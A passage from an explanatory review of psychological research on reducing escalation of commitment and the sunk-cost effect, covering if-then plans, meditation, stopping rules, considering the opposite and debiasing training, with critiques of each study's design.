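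The second poker experiment had 102 participants, about half of them school pupils, and added a group with no plan. The two planning groups linked their response to the appearance of a new card, whether or not the situation looked unfavourable. The table shows the fitted model's estimate of how often a typical participant would pay for another card.

| Chance of losing | Plan to decide quickly | No plan | Plan to deliberate |
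|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 73% | 74% | 65% |

Deliberators responded more to the odds than people who had planned to decide quickly, though the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.048). For someone wondering whether to make a plan, the more important comparison is between deliberators and people with no plan. Doerflinger and colleagues don't report a test of that difference, which is smaller than the one they did test, so it may be due to chance. Even the deliberators would have paid for another card in about two-thirds of the nearly hopeless cases. They also took only 3.37 seconds over each decision, against 3.15 for people with no plan, which is hardly thorough deliberation.

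The researchers did not compare how much money the groups won, which would have been the most direct measure of whether deliberating helped.

People can also plan to take an outsider's view. Doerflinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) in which groups played city councillors paying for a new kindergarten. Some groups planned to judge the project, before each investment, as neutral observers who were not responsible for earlier decisions. These groups escalated their commitment less than the others. Gollwitzer is an author of every study of if-then plans described here, so replications by an independent laboratory would be valuable.

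### Thinking about hopes

Other techniques try to change a person's motivation or mood before the decision, without mentioning the project. Molden and Hui (2011), in *Promoting De-Escalation of Commitment*, had people write about either their hopes and aspirations or their duties and obligations before an apparently unrelated investment decision. Writing about hopes was meant to induce what psychologists call a promotion focus, a concern with gains and growth, and writing about duties a prevention focus, a concern with safety and avoiding losses.

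In one of the decisions, a version of the aeroplane scenario, about 80% of participants normally chose to spend the last million dollars, but fewer than 60% did after writing about their hopes. Writing about duties did not have this effect. Molden and Hui argue that people thinking about gains worry less about losses and notice more alternatives, so they have less need to justify what they have already spent.

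Because everyone had already spent the money, the result can't show that writing about hopes reduced the influence of past spending. The writing might have made people less interested in an inferior plane even if they had spent nothing on it.

A focus on gains may not always help people stop. Barsky and Zyphur (2016), in *Disentangling sunk-costs and completion proximity*, argue that focusing on gains and focusing on avoiding losses give people different reasons to escalate their commitment. For example, a homeowner who thinks about their hopes might picture the new kitchen and want to finish the work.

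Molden recommends a more direct approach in the Association for Psychological Science's *Thoughts of Hopes, Opportunities Keep People From Clinging to Failing Investments*. He says the producers of a Spider-Man musical might have cancelled it if they had asked at any point how likely it was to make money. According to the article, the show would have to be wildly successful to earn back its estimated 65 million dollars. That is true, but under the rule about past spending, all that matters is whether ticket sales would exceed the costs still to come.

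Strough and colleagues (2016), in *What Were They Thinking?*, tried to change what people thought about the project itself. American adults of all ages read about a failing plan that was half complete. Some were asked to focus on how to improve the situation, others on their thoughts and feelings, and a control group got no instruction. Only the focus on thoughts and feelings made people less inclined to complete the plan, and it seemed to work partly by reducing thoughts about eventual success. Hopes about the project may therefore strengthen commitment, although hopes about life in general may loosen it.

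### Meditation

In *Debiasing the Mind Through Meditation*, Hafenbrack, Kinias and Barsade (2014) tested whether a short session of mindfulness helps people ignore sunk costs. Participants listened to a 15-minute recording that told them to concentrate on their breathing, while a control group let their minds wander. Both groups then responded to a sunk-cost scenario. In one experiment, 78% of the meditators resisted the sunk cost, compared with 44% of the control group. In another, the figures were 53% and 29%.

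The proposed explanation is that meditation draws attention to the present, so people think less about the past and the future, and that this reduces their negative emotion, which makes it easier to let the investment go. Data from a further experiment fitted this sequence. But the researchers varied only the meditation, so they cannot rule out that something else about it changed both people's feelings and their choices.

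Hafenbrack and Vohs (2018), in *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance*, found that short meditation sessions also made people less motivated to do a range of tasks, partly because they thought less about the future. When someone is deciding whether to keep spending on a project, lower motivation looks the same as resistance to sunk costs. An owner who meditates and then stops the renovation may have stopped caring about the 60,000 euros or may have lost interest in the house.

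Testing people on a project with no past spending would separate these explanations, because a general loss of motivation would make them less likely to continue there too. The effects are large for a 15-minute breathing exercise, so a bigger, preregistered replication might well find smaller ones.

### Good advice that people did not follow

The evidence on psychological distance suggested that people might handle their own projects better by asking what they would advise someone else to do. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* (Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer, 2018) tested a close version of this idea with a real project. Each of 106 participants had 15 euros to spend on materials such as straws, tape and balloons, and half an hour to design and build something that would protect a raw egg from a three-metre drop. If the egg survived, they kept any unspent money.

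At the end, the researchers offered participants another construction, which they could not see. It had a 50% chance of success, compared with about 30% for constructions built in earlier tests. Before choosing, 52 of the participants considered what a new project leader who had worked on neither construction should do, and 45 of them said the new leader should take the alternative.

When they chose for themselves, 45 of the 52 (86.5%) kept their own construction, compared with 87% of the control group, which had not considered the new leader. With groups of this size, an effect of up to about 13 percentage points could have gone undetected. But the intervention clearly did not lead most people to act on their own advice.

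The result doesn't necessarily show that participants were irrational. Those who kept their own construction gave it a 56% chance of success on average, compared with 64% for the alternative. By their own estimates, the alternative was therefore worth only 40 cents more to someone with 5 euros left, and many of them said they wanted to find out whether their design worked. A new leader would not be curious in the same way, so recommending one option and choosing the other could be consistent. But participants were too optimistic, since only about a third of the constructions they kept protected the egg. At a one-third chance, keeping their own cost them about 83 cents.

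Domeier and colleagues attribute the choice to a need to feel competent. People who kept their own construction said it made them feel more in control and more effective than the alternative did. But they gave these ratings after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choice. The experiment also had no group that chose between two constructions without having built either, so it can't show how much of the preference came from the time and money invested and how much from having built the construction themselves.

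The control groups in the meditation experiments were more willing to give up what they had invested, but they only had to imagine it. Domeier and colleagues suggest that working on a real project makes people more reluctant to abandon it. If so, techniques that work in imagined scenarios about planes may be less effective for real projects, such as a half-finished house renovation.

### Stopping rules and accountability

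An organisation can also change its procedure so that a good decision depends less on the decision maker's state of mind. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several such changes. Participants chose which of two beers a company should promote, learned that it had sold badly, and then divided more marketing money between the two. Three changes made them give less to the failing beer: setting a minimum sales target in advance and changing course if sales fell below it, judging managers on how they made the decision rather than on its outcome, and making a bad result less threatening to their self-esteem.

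Minimum targets resemble if-then plans, and Henderson and colleagues mention research on financial budgets as further evidence that limits set in advance can prevent escalation. But a limit can be badly chosen. The table applies three rules to two house owners. In both cases the builder has found rot, so finishing would now add an average of 60,000 euros to the house's value instead of 80,000, allowing for the chance of failure. The first owner has spent 60,000 euros and has 70,000 left to pay, so should stop. The second has spent 110,000 and has 20,000 left to pay, so should continue.

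| Rule | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if total spending will exceed 120,000 euros | Stops | Stops |
| Stop if the remaining cost exceeds 80,000, the average gain expected at the start | Continues | Continues |
| After any structural damage, estimate the cost and gain again and compare them | Stops | Continues |

The rule on total spending makes the second owner give up 60,000 euros to save 20,000. It wrongly treats past spending as a reason to stop, just as the sunk-cost effect wrongly treats it as a reason to continue. The rule on remaining cost ignores past spending, but nobody updated it when the chance of success fell. The last rule gives the right answer in both cases if the new estimates are accurate. An owner who makes them in a hurry, or rings only the cheapest builder, may get the wrong answer, so a simple limit can be better for someone who doesn't trust their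 judgement under pressure.

Stopping too early is also a mistake. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, distinguish between persisting with failing projects and abandoning promising ones too soon, and ask how making either mistake affects a person's next decision. Simonson and Staw's participants made decisions about a failing beer, so the experiment could show whether a rule prevents persistence but not how many good products it would end.

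Accountability can also make people more committed, depending on what they have to account for. Henderson and colleagues made participants justify their choice of strategy in order to make them reluctant to change it. A board that wants an honest reassessment should therefore ask a manager, before the results come in, to explain how they will decide. Asking why they were right to start invites a defence of the original choice. This timing fits Kunda's observation that having to justify a judgement helps only if people know they will have to do so before they see the evidence.

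### Considering the opposite, and training

Some techniques target one-sided reasoning directly. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, returned to the study in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment each found fault with research that contradicted their views. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be fair did not help, but considering the opposite removed the bias.

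The difference suggests that the participants already believed they were being fair and did not know what to do differently. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. An owner who dismisses a surveyor's report because the visit lasted only 20 minutes can ask whether they would have made the same complaint if the report had said that the joists were sound. If not, the short visit is a poor reason to dismiss the report. The instruction applies to evidence that people already have, so an owner who never rings the surveyor would also need to ask which calls they would make if they were hoping to stop.

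Training is meant to make this kind of reasoning last. Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990), in *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, briefly taught people the rule about sunk costs. Participants applied it to kinds of problem the training had not covered, and some effect remained a month later. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, taught people about several biases, including confirmation bias, in a single session with a video or a computer game. The session immediately reduced participants' bias scores by roughly a fifth to a third, and much of the improvement remained at least two months later.

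People who have just learned the "right" answer may give it on a test without using it in their own lives. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) addressed this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Graduate students did debiasing training either before or after an apparently unrelated business case about a racing team, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Those who trained first were less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. The course timetable determined who trained first, so assignment was not random, and the students had no stake in the case. The result shows that training can carry over to a new problem, but not that it still works for someone who has already spent 60,000 euros on a half-finished renovation.

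### Before, during or instead of the goal

The techniques differ in when they act and in whether they change the judgement or the goal.

| Technique | When people use it | What it seems to change |
|---|---|---|
| Training about biases | Before adopting a goal | How people judge evidence and costs |
| Stopping rules, and accountability for the process | Before starting, or before results arrive | What people do when results are bad |
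| If-then plan to think | Before results arrive | How closely decisions follow recent results |
| If-then plan to switch | Before results arrive | What people do, whatever their opinion |
| Considering the opposite | While judging evidence | How people judge evidence |
| Advising someone else | While deciding | The advice, but not the person's own choice |
| Writing about hopes, meditation | Just before deciding | Willingness to continue, for uncertain reasons |
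| Weighing pros and cons after committing | During pursuit | Commitment, which rises |
| Action crisis | After repeated setbacks | Commitment, which falls |

Only an action crisis clearly weakens commitment to the goal itself, and people don't choose to have one. Among the deliberate techniques, a plan to switch comes closest, but in the experiments it led people to drop a method while keeping the goal.

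Considering the opposite and training seem most likely to correct judgement, because they change how people treat evidence. It is less clear whether writing about hopes and meditating do so. They made people more willing to stop, but a weaker wish for the goal would do the same, and the experiments mostly used projects that the researchers thought people should abandon.

Testing a technique on a mixture of good and bad projects would show whether it corrects judgement or weakens the goal. If it corrects judgement, people should quit the failing projects and keep the promising ones, whereas if it weakens the goal, they should quit both. The best example so far is the first poker experiment, where planning to deliberate made people quit more often with very bad odds and less often with better ones, although the comparison group had planned to be hasty.
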